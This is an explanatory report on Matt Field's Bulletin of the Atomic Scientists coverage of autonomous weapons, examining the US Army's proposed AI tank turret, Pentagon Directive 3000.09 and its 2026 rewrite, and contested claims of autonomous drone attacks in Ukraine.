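# Matt Field's reporting on autonomous weapons, military drones and the Ukraine war

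## Who Matt Field is and what the reporting covers

Matt Field is an associate editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit American magazine and website about nuclear weapons, climate change and other man-made dangers. Some of Field's work there covers autonomous weapon systems, which, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners and headline writers call the lethal ones killer robots.

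Field came to the subject as a general news reporter. According to *Matt Field*, an undated staff biography from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he previously produced news for Japan's public television, covering the White House, Congress and presidential races, and reported for print outlets in the Midwest and on the East Coast. He has a master's degree in journalism from Northwestern University.

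Field writes about more than weapons, and much of the reporting in recent years has been on biosecurity and health. In April 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was promoting a magazine article by Field on what falling vaccination rates could cost the US economy. In some regions those rates are well below the level that stops measles outbreaks. The Bulletin's coverage of biosecurity and of Hiroshima and Nagasaki includes other stories by Field.

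### Why a nuclear magazine covers military AI

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of University of Chicago scientists founded the Bulletin in 1945. The Chicago scientists had helped build the first atomic weapons in the Manhattan Project, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026). Two years later the magazine created the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for apocalypse. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets it every year. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 2018, at 90 seconds in 2024 and at 85 seconds in January 2026.

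The Bulletin's founders worried about more than the atomic bomb. Eugene Rabinowitch, a co-founder and Manhattan Project veteran, spoke of the "Pandora's box of modern science." Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's executive director, used the phrase in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Rachel Bronson's Interview*, recorded in November 2016. She said the Bulletin informs the public about climate change and emerging technologies as well as nuclear weapons. On that view, the atomic bomb and autonomous weapons are earlier and later examples of the same general problem.

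Some of the machines are also nuclear weapons, which makes the connection more direct. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has run an article on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo, and reported that Russia wanted 30 of them. Another article was about whether an autonomous nuclear weapon should fire if it determined with 99 percent confidence that a nuclear war was about to begin. In April 2026 Ulysse Richard and Yorgo El Moubayed pointed out in the Bulletin that militaries are building AI into systems that help commanders make decisions in a crisis, although there are no real-world data about nuclear war to train it on.

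The magazine has no single position on autonomous weapons. One article called for the United States to drop its opposition to a treaty on killer robots. Another argued that AI might make weapons more accurate and so reduce civilian deaths, and a third argued that nobody could regulate these weapons sensibly before agreeing on what they are. An argument published in the Bulletin therefore reflects its writer's view, and on this subject the writer was usually not Field.

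### The articles under Field's name

Only one weapons story is certainly Field's, the October 22, 2019 report on the US Army. Four other Bulletin items may also be Field's, but the evidence for that is weaker.

| Article | Date | Byline | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Top US Army official: Build AI weapons first, then design safety" | October 22, 2019 | Field | The Army's acquisitions chief wanted a tank gun that finds and shoots targets by itself, with safety controls to follow. |
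| "Trump orders some sort of vague action in the AI arms race" | February 2019, the month of the order | Possibly Field | President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order, with few specifics and little detail on funding. |
| "Dog catchers, drone swarms, anti-vaxxers, gain of function, and more" | 2021 round-up | Possibly Field | The Bulletin picked out its best stories of the year on disruptive technology, including lethal autonomous weapons. |
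| "In Syria, Russia found the chance to showcase its swagger–and its robot weapons" | Not established | Unconfirmed | Russia used the Syrian civil war to test its robotic and autonomous weapons, and weapons makers showed some of their products at a convention in Moscow. |
| "The United Nations and the future of warfare" | Not established | Unconfirmed | Countries are making such rapid progress with autonomous weapons that a UN ban may come too late. |

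The evidence for the two "possibly" entries is circumstantial. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has a story by Field under its "AI arms race" tag, and the item on Trump's order would fit there. It also has a story by Field under its disruptive technologies heading, which could be the 2021 round-up, but many other stories would fit that heading too.

The United Nations article is the easiest one to wrongly attribute to Field, because his name appears beside it in the credit "Illustration by Matt Field." That credit shows only that he made the composite picture, not who wrote the article. The same picture, with the same credit, accompanies the October 2019 report.

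A limited search found no stories by Field from 2022 to 2026 about drones in the Ukraine war. The archive of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists may contain some, along with more of his pieces on Pentagon policy or short news items. Zachary Kallenborn wrote the Bulletin's better-known articles on whether anyone has used a killer robot in Libya or Ukraine. The magazine has also published articles by Sara Goudarzi on how cheap drones are changing warfare, by Arthur Holland Michel on how outdated language hides the risks of autonomous weapons, and by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, on drone swarms. Field's 2019 report mentions that Scharre helped write the Pentagon policy it discusses.

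What can be tested, then, is one confirmed news report by Field and a much larger body of Bulletin writing around it.

### Who picks the target

Nearly every argument about these weapons is about the moment in an attack when something becomes the target. An example with an explosive drone and an army truck on a road is enough to show the possibilities.

If the drone is remotely piloted, a pilot finds the truck through the drone's camera, chooses it as a target after judging it to be military, and steers the drone into it. This is true even when the pilot is far away. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a Washington think tank, described long-range drones in Ukraine that remain under "direct human control," with pilots able to use a live picture from the drone to send it to a new target in mid-flight. It rejected the common description of these drones as cheap cruise missiles,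 because a cruise missile doesn't give anyone a continuous view of the scene or a chance to change the target based on that view.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen, though it may steer itself to them. Here the pilot still finds the truck and marks it on a screen. Software then keeps the drone aimed at the truck and flies the last stretch of the attack, a function known as terminal guidance. This lets the drone finish its dive even if jamming or low ground cuts the radio link in the final seconds.

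A drone that attacks without a person marking its target is an autonomous weapon system. A crew might launch one toward a stretch of road with its software set to attack military vehicles. The software classifies a shape in the camera image as a military truck, and the drone dives. The crew chose the road, the time and the type of target, but no person chose that truck or had the chance to notice if the software had mistaken a farmer's truck for an army one.

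The most widely used definitions of autonomous weapons are similar. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines them as "any weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention," which Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) called perhaps the closest thing to a standard explanation. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, describes them as weapons that can attack objects and people "without further human intervention" once activated. It also calls the name "killer robots" misleading, which is fair, because a drone can look the same whether or not it is autonomous.

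This makes actual products hard to classify. Undark's example was the DroneHunter, a counter-drone system from the American company Fortem that was already in use in Ukraine. It can act independently once a person approves, and many customers require a human operator. Undark judged it one small step short of the Red Cross definition. If that step is a matter of settings, the same machine can be semi-autonomous for one customer and autonomous for another, and a photograph can't show which it is.

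Those customers insist on an arrangement called "human in the loop", in which the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that attack. In the truck example, the drone might find the truck by itself, send back a picture and wait for approval. An operator who can only call off a dive that the drone has already begun is not in the loop, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

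However, approval can be cursory. An operator with twenty drones, each sending a picture of a vehicle, might have two seconds to press yes or no for each one. Because a person approves every attack, there is a human in the loop and human intervention as the Red Cross words it, but the operator may not have exercised any judgment.

Meaningful human control is an attempt to address that gap. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, coined the phrase, and much of the UN debate on lethal autonomous weapons came to center on it, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a ban. Many states and campaigners want it written into law. Human Rights Watch (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks." The operator with two seconds per picture may well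 lack that control, even though the system would not count as an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross wording.

Nobody has settled what "meaningful human control" requires. The words "individual attacks" imply that a human must control the attack on each truck. But someone could argue that a commander has enough control by sending the drone for ten minutes to a road that only enemy armor uses, with instructions to ignore everything else. The first reading rules out this drone and the second allows it, so governments can endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about which weapons it prohibits.

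The term "loitering munition" also causes confusion in reporting on Ukraine. It means an explosive drone that circles an area and dives on a target once one is found. A pilot watching the video may find the target, or the software may find it on its own, and the term covers both cases. Some loitering munitions are advertised as able to find targets without a pilot, but a report that one struck a truck doesn't show whether it did so.

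### The disputed points

Field wrote in 2019 that Defense Department policy "mandates human control" over autonomous weapons. But another Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, "US killer robot policy: Full speed ahead," argued that the policy allows the department to buy and use technology that could kill based on a machine's decision.

Open-source analysts suspected that Russian forces in Ukraine had used a loitering munition that can pick its own target. By contrast, Longreads, a site that recommends long-form journalism, summarized Undark's reporting as showing drones that can target people but are still under human direction.

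UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants international law to ban machines that kill people without human control. The news site Common Dreams named the United States, Russia and Israel among the military powers that have resisted negotiating a treaty to ban them.

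## The Army's AI tank gun and the Pentagon's policy on human control

In October 2019 Bruce Jette, then the US Army's acquisitions chief, described an AI-controlled tank turret he wanted to build. It would tell a Volkswagen from an infantry fighting vehicle and shoot the fighting vehicle. Jette, a former tank officer with a doctorate from MIT, pointedly left out the human operator: "Did you hear me anywhere in there say 'man in the loop?'" He said an interface for safety concerns could come later. Field (2019), in *Top US Army official*, treated this as a call for weapons that need no human involvement, and included comments from the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute.

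Field took the October remarks from a Defense News story, *Can the Army perfect an AI strategy* (Atherton, 2019), which gave Jette's sequence in more detail. Once switched on, the turret would find vehicles, classify them, identify threats and rank them, partly by whether they were approaching or driving away. It would then work out how to hit each one, and fire. Field left out Atherton's caution that this was a "thought experiment" and probably further off than AI weapons for use against drones.

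### Jette's case for the turret

Jette's main argument was that the crew that sees the enemy first and shoots first usually wins a tank battle, and a computer can do both faster than people. In January 2019 Jette had made the same argument about artillery. Jette told the Defense Writers Group (2019) that if an enemy fires a large salvo and a person must approve every shot at an incoming shell, "there's not enough men to put in the loop." Cox (2019), in *Army Looking at AI-Controlled Weapons to Counter Enemy Fire*, reported that Jette also wanted a command system to stop weapons from firing "with no constraints."

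The artillery example is persuasive but a poor guide to the turret. An incoming shell has nobody inside it, and the US military already had automatic systems that shoot down rockets and missiles. The turret would fire at vehicles with crews, and might mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Jette answered that soldiers under extreme stress may make more mistakes than a properly programmed machine, but only testing could show whether that is true.

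The second argument, about engineering, was that it would be easier to build the whole sequence once and add stops afterward. Jette expected "1,000 interface problems" if separate teams built the pieces and then tried to join them. That method makes sense in a laboratory, because engineers learn how fast the complete system can run before anyone decides where a person should slow it down. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, praised the project on similar grounds, saying that the debate over what to let such weapons do needed hard data. But a gun built this way already works without the stops, so someone could remove them.

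### What the video added, and what Field missed

Field also found a little-watched YouTube video of a talk Jette gave in May 2019. Jette said the turret would not request permission to fire: "It hunts for targets and then goes and kills them." The video was Field's most useful addition to the earlier coverage because it showed that the October remark was not a slip and described the turret more bluntly than the Defense News story had.

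However, the trade publication Breaking Defense apparently covered the same event in June, in *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019), and followed it with an interview. Jette said there that "there would always be a man" involved. A person might confirm each shot, or might look at five targets the system had identified and approve them all at once. Jette also promised that engineers would install the safeties before anyone loaded ammunition.

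Field's headline, "Build AI weapons first, then design safety," therefore fairly describes the order in which Jette wanted to do the work. But a reader could easily conclude that the gun might fire live rounds before it had any safeties, which Jette had ruled out in a June interview, four months earlier. Field should have included that interview, even though the Army didn't reply to his request for comment and Jette again left out the operator in his October remarks.

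Field quoted three people in response to Jette, but only Conn had commented to the Bulletin, by email. Scharre's and Russell's comments came from a February 2019 Quartz article, published before either of Jette's talks about the turret. The article covered the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), an Army project to help armored vehicles find and engage targets at least three times faster. Jette's turret was to use ATLAS technology.

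### Scharre, Russell and Conn

Scharre compared ATLAS to a car's blind-spot monitor, which warns the driver but does not steer. In his account, the software finds the enemy tank and helps to aim, and the gunner gets more time to decide whether to fire. Better aim could also reduce civilian deaths and accidental attacks on friendly troops. ATLAS project officer Bob Stephan told Breaking Defense (2019) that the gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a switch.

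Field correctly objected that the comparison didn't fully capture the turret Jette described. But Scharre had not been describing that turret, and Field's report includes no new comment from him about it.

Russell feared that the military would drop its requirements for human control "as soon as it's politically convenient to do so." The hardware gives this fear some support because, as Breaking Defense pointed out, someone could rig a motor to press the ATLAS firing switch in place of a human hand. When Russell heard in June that one officer might clear a whole group of targets, he replied that the algorithm would then be deciding what to recognize and when to fire. That is accurate only if the officer approves the list by reflex, without really examining all five pictures.

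Conn agreed with Jette about speed but drew the opposite conclusion. Conn wrote that many countries at the United Nations promise to keep meaningful human control over these weapons, but that Jette's remarks suggested this was unlikely to be feasible. If people are too slow to supervise the weapon, governments have to decide whether they want it at all. Jette's list of five targets is a partial answer, since an officer can approve several shots with one decision. This works only if the vehicles stay recognizable and the officer has time to look at them.

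### Does the policy mandate human control?

Field wrote that the Defense Department "has a policy that mandates human control in autonomous weapons systems." The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The standard is nearly the same in both versions. Anyone who commands or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

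That requirement is weaker than human control over each attack. A commander could meet it by choosing only where and when an autonomous weapon will hunt for targets. The directive doesn't define "appropriate." In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

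Seven months before Field's report, Scharre, who helped write the policy, told Breaking Defense it was "a common misconception" that the policy requires a human in the loop (*Fear & Loathing In AI*, 2019). A Pentagon spokesperson, Elissa Smith, told the same reporter that the phrase does not appear in the directive and advised against using it to describe the department's requirements.

The 2012 version allowed some weapons without special approval, including semi-autonomous ones and certain defensive systems under human supervision. Anything else needed the agreement of three senior officials. Scharre compared this review to a stop sign, where a driver halts, looks and may then go on. "It's not a red light," he said. By March 2019, no weapon had needed that review.

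So Field's sentence is wrong if "human control" means that a person must approve each attack. The mistake may have come from Quartz, which described a "section of US military law" requiring some human involvement in the decision to fire, and paraphrased Scharre as saying that the law required a person to make that decision. Quartz's follow-up, *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?*, changed "law" to "policy." The difference matters for Russell's prediction because the Pentagon had no ban to drop, and its leaders could rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

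### The turret under the 2023 rules

The 2012 version of the directive would have applied to Jette's turret, but the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) explains the process more clearly. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator." The turret in the May video fits that definition almost exactly, but the versions Jette described in June would be classified differently.

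| Version of the turret | What the operator does | Classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 talk | Switches it on | Autonomous | Yes |
| Same turret with an override | Watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, if it hunts for targets |
| June interview, "on the loop" | Approves five identified targets together | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
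| June interview, "in the loop" | Confirms each shot | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |

The third row depends on the operator choosing particular vehicles. Operators of semi-autonomous weapons may select a "specific target group," such as one formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank doesn't count as a group. An order to shoot every Russian-made fighting vehicle in a valley would make the turret autonomous. A harder case comes from Just Security, which found it unclear whether drones launched at a tank formation could hunt for the individual tanks if the formation scattered before the drones arrived.

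Because of the condition in the last two rows, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior review. Adding Jette's safety interface would therefore not avoid the review if a crew could switch it off to let the gun choose its own targets.

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships, or remotely piloted and autonomous craft, so long as their targets are materiel. For bases and crewed platforms, the purpose must be to intercept sudden or overwhelming attacks. Jette's artillery example would probably qualify, but a turret used to search for enemy vehicles would not. The remaining exemption covers only non-lethal and non-kinetic force, such as jamming, so it would not apply to a cannon.

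Three officials must approve the turret in a first review before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area that commanders intend. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. Safety must therefore be part of the design by this point, even if the engineers built the firing sequence first.

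The turret must pass a second review before troops can use it. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official on the panel. By this stage the Army must have demonstrated the controls and the training, tested the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it doesn't work as intended. A full legal review must also be complete.

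For major programs, formal development starts at an acquisition decision called Milestone B. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation stage. Before then, an experimental turret could exist, and might even fire live rounds on a test range, without either of the policy's senior reviews. The general rules on design and testing would still apply. Jette's plan to build the whole system first and add the stops later could comply with the policy for a long time.

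In cases of "urgent military need," the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. Under the 2012 version of the policy, all three reviewing officials had to agree to ask for a waiver, but under the 2023 version any one of four officials can ask. The 2012 waiver explicitly left the legal review in place. The 2023 waiver has no such exception, but legal reviews are still required by a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover. Congress has since included a section on notification of waivers, Section 1061, in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

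### Critics of the directive

In February 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticized the revised directive as an inadequate response to the loss of human control over force. They wanted binding law. They have good grounds for concern, because the directive allows an autonomous weapon to go into service if it passes both reviews, and a waiver can remove even that requirement.

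The Pentagon has never presented the directive as a ban. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the purpose was to ensure the department could develop and field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needed them. According to Breaking Defense, Scharre considered the revision a practical improvement because the old version required officials to hold a review without explaining how.

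This is a reasonable defense if the reviews are rigorous, but outsiders can't check whether they are. The spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the United States did not authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It had seen no reports to the contrary, but also no direct statement from the department that it was not deploying them.

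The directive requires AI in weapons to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). These findings are a reason not to assume that written safeguards work as intended, though neither shows that a weapon skipped a senior review.

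### The 2026 dispute and the order to rewrite the directive

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). It blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

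Anthropic's terms on autonomous weapons were stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows such weapons after review. A company that accepted "any lawful use" would be relying on a Pentagon process, which the Pentagon can change, to decide which of these weapons went ahead.

President Trump soon ordered the department to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave it 90 days, until September 3. The memorandum also required a review every year, the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable AI systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." Jette's turret with an override could meet that definition even if nobody approved its targets.

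While the rewrite was pending, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop." The same misreading appeared in Field's 2019 report, and a Pentagon spokesperson corrected it that year.

Some members of Congress wanted firmer rules. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He worried that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less concerned about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully pass a law defining the human role in decisions about force.

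The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill in June that would do part of this by writing the senior review into law and requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop these weapons. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urged the Pentagon to use the technology as much as possible. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the department. Liang noted that the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut by two-thirds the testing office that would check the weapons under the Senate bill.

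A limited search found no report that the Pentagon had issued the updated directive by early December 2026, though it may have done so without attracting coverage. The department meanwhile continued with its plans for using such weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By December 2, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

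## Autonomous weapons in the Ukraine war: what is claimed and what can be shown

No Ukraine story by Field has turned up. But less than three weeks after the full-scale invasion began in February 2022, Zachary Kallenborn asked in the Bulletin whether Russia had used a killer robot in Ukraine (*Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?*, 2022). Photographs from Kyiv showed the crumpled metal airframe of a small drone, which open-source analysts identified as a Russian loitering munition called the KUB-BLA. Kallenborn reported that, according to the manufacturer, the drone could either strike coordinates entered by soldiers or select targets autonomously. The Dutch organization Pax had said that soldiers upload an image and the drone uses AI to recognize and classify objects in real time.

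### Two readings of the war

Some observers took cases like this as evidence that killer robots were already in use. Scientific American treated stories of autonomous attacks in Libya in 2020 as rumors, but wrote that reports from Ukraine had "cemented the idea that AI drones are now being used." The magazine described weapons that compare sensor data with stored profiles of tanks, radar systems and human beings.

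Others thought that people were still choosing the targets and that manufacturers were exaggerating. The think tank CSIS responded to another story about the KUB-BLA, in WIRED, with an article titled *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, which belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told Fortune (2022) that a human operator still made the targeting decision with loitering munitions, "but it is easy to remove that." In April 2022, Paul Scharre estimated that drones with effective AI target recognition were five to ten years away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *War ethics*.

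Part of this disagreement is about words. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists summarized Kallenborn's article as saying that, if the analysts were right, someone had used a weapon "capable of using AI to pick a target." That could be true even if soldiers had typed in the target's coordinates. The photographs did not establish that the KUB-BLA had the advertised software or that its crew had switched it on, and both would be needed to show that software chose the target.

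There were good reasons to distrust the advertising. The KUB-BLA's maker, ZALA Aero, is a subsidiary of the arms maker Kalashnikov, which wants to sell drones. Russia had also promoted the Uran-9, an armed robot resembling a small tank, before testing it in Syria. Operators could control it from only 300 to 500 meters away in towns with low buildings, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

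The Uran-9 also couldn't hit targets effectively with its cannon while moving. The American Foreign Policy Council pointed out a sign of this in a publicly released test video, where the robot fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when it had stopped. The Uran-9's failures show that a manufacturer's video proves little about how a weapon will perform in a war, though they don't show that the KUB-BLA's software was fictional.

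### Why wreckage and video rarely settle the question

The Bulletin had run into the same problem over Libya in 2021. A UN report suggested that a Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone with an autonomous mode, had hunted down retreating troops who were fighting the UN-recognized government. One Bulletin article said this was "quite possibly" a killer robot. Another argued that such an attack would be extremely hard to verify, a more basic difficulty that much of the press coverage had missed.

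It is hard to show that a drone attacked autonomously because piloted and autonomous drones are built in similar ways. Both need a camera for steering, both may carry a processor, and both dive into the target and explode. Someone who finds the pieces can often identify the model, but if that model can be piloted or autonomous, either mode leaves much the same pieces. Video of the dive also looks the same whether a pilot or software is steering. Futurism's *Is Russia using "killer robots" to neutralize its targets?* reported Kallenborn's point that AI targeting and remote piloting may be nearly impossible to tell apart after a KUB-BLA attack.

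The best evidence would be a record of what the operator saw and did, but the attacking side normally holds that record, if it exists. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Gerald Mako noted that a drone working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video feed, which makes violations of the law of war harder to verify and easier to deny. Without such records, a drone company can also claim an autonomous attack with little fear that anyone will disprove it.

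### How jamming leads to terminal guidance

A pilot flying an explosive drone depends on two radio signals, the video coming back and the steering commands going out. A jammer beside the target can block both in the last part of the flight, when the drone is close to the jammer and far from the pilot. Terminal guidance avoids this problem by letting the drone steer itself during that part of the flight.

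WhoWhatWhy watched a Ukrainian manufacturer, The Fourth Law, test such a system on an old Lada. An operator launched a small drone toward the car, and an employee asked for an attack "from 200 meters with a big dive." After the operator locked on to the car, the drone flew itself, correcting its path as it dived. Just before impact, the operator took back control and called off the attack so that the car could be used in the next test.

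In this attack a person picked the car, so the weapon was semi-autonomous. But the operator could spare the Lada only because the radio link was working. If the link were jammed, the drone would keep flying toward its locked target, even if a child stepped out of the car. A lock can also shift to the wrong object or lose its target. Reported target-lock failures in Russia's Lancet loitering munition in 2023 and 2024 are evidence about how it follows a target, but they can't show whether a person or software chose that target.

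Autonomous navigation appears to bring a large military benefit. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS assessment, estimated that it raises a drone's chance of successfully engaging its target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. CSIS described this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges allow anything from three and a half times to eight, so the figures are rough. CSIS added that precision was not very high and that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. Even so, a large improvement that also lets less skilled operators fly the drones explains why an army would want the software even if it did not want to hand over the choice of target.

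That choice can still shift gradually. Vasyl Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report on AI in the Ukrainian forces, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, and now without an operator"), quotes a speaker who was delighted that the AI could detect a target from a kilometer away and mark it with a square when a person might not see it at all. If the operator then approves the target, the weapon is still semi-autonomous. But an operator who can't see the target has little basis for rejecting it, and an engineer could remove the approval step without changing anything else on the drone.

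A shortage of soldiers gives Ukraine another reason to remove it. Frontline units were at 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, and some at 30 percent, according to The Cipher Brief. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, wanted to get drone operators off the battlefield, at first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worried that such incentives would displace human targeting completely.

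The main practical reason to keep a person involved is that the software makes mistakes. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* called the human in the loop "more like a safety measure," because object recognition had gone wrong in some cases. CSIS found that recognition models needed constant updates with real battlefield data as the enemy got better at evading them. Decoys exploit the same weakness. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped") reported in October 2026 that the use of AI drones was growing. In it, Maksym Savanevskyi explained why jamming might stop working and what dummy targets could achieve.

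By the end of 2025, the strongest evidence was for widespread terminal guidance. Press reports claimed more. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) said that AI-powered Ukrainian drones had chosen when and how to attack Russian forces. Drones that coordinate the timing of an attack are an advance, but "when and how" doesn't rule out that a commander had given them the target beforehand.

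### The "Terminator mode" test

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist published Matthew Sparkes's report *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) listed the report because one of its professors, Mariarosaria Taddeo, had commented on it. The test it described had taken place about two years earlier. Some readers may know the story from August, when Mako published its article.

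The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. According to dev.ua, he said the Ukrainian military launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometers in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode," in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. "Whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Mako also reported that the drones cut their communications link before the search.

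If that description is accurate, these were autonomous weapons by any of the usual definitions, because people chose the area and the time but did not select the soldiers as targets. The instruction to destroy everything also makes the test legally and morally worse than using a drone set to attack only tanks, because a wounded soldier or a civilian in the area would have been a target.

However, the evidence that it happened is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the deaths, but Kokhanovskyy was the source of the claim, so this was not independent confirmation. The accounts also differ on the result. *Line Crossed?* reported two Russian soldiers killed, while dev.ua reported several soldiers killed and a truck destroyed. Drones that had cut their link couldn't have sent back pictures of the attack, so the count would have to come from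 another source, such as a separate drone watching the area.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test and, according to Mako, is unlikely to do so. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Tom's Hardware reported that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. It also reported that officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government was discussing with defense companies how to loosen the rules. Mako described the ban more broadly, as covering AI in the final stage of interception. That wording can't be right, because such a ban would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukrainian companies demonstrate to journalists.

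The legal force of the ban is also unclear. GZERO Media's interviewee said that Ukraine had no legislation or regulation on military AI, only a white paper from the digital ministry that aimed not to limit it. The military could issue a ban by order without a law, but it could also change the order quickly.

According to Tom's Hardware, one academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown that drones fight better with humans in the loop. That is possible, since *Line Crossed?* described the test as a one-off. But the ban or unreliable software would also explain why nobody repeated it.

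### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

A Russian attack provides much better physical evidence. On July 6, 2026, drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. In August The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who had examined wreckage from several Molniya drones, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Some of their evidence for autonomy was stronger than the rest.

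| What investigators reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas for an operator, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering by radio as they arrived | A drone flying to preset coordinates could be silent too |
| They carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers | They could process pictures on board | The same computer could be used only for navigation |
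| The computer held images of the terrain | The drone could use them to stay on course | Staying on course is not choosing a target |
| The code listed kinds of objects to recognize and attack | Software could choose a target at the end of the flight | The description of the code comes from Ukrainian experts |

Only the code bears directly on who chose the target. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin, according to The Insider, but anyone can buy that computer for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile. Officials showed the Times reporters the wreckage of two drones with the modules inside, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine is also at war with the country it was accusing. None of this makes the account unlikely, and it is far more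 detailed than anything published about the KUB-BLA. An examination of the code by an outside laboratory could make the account much stronger.

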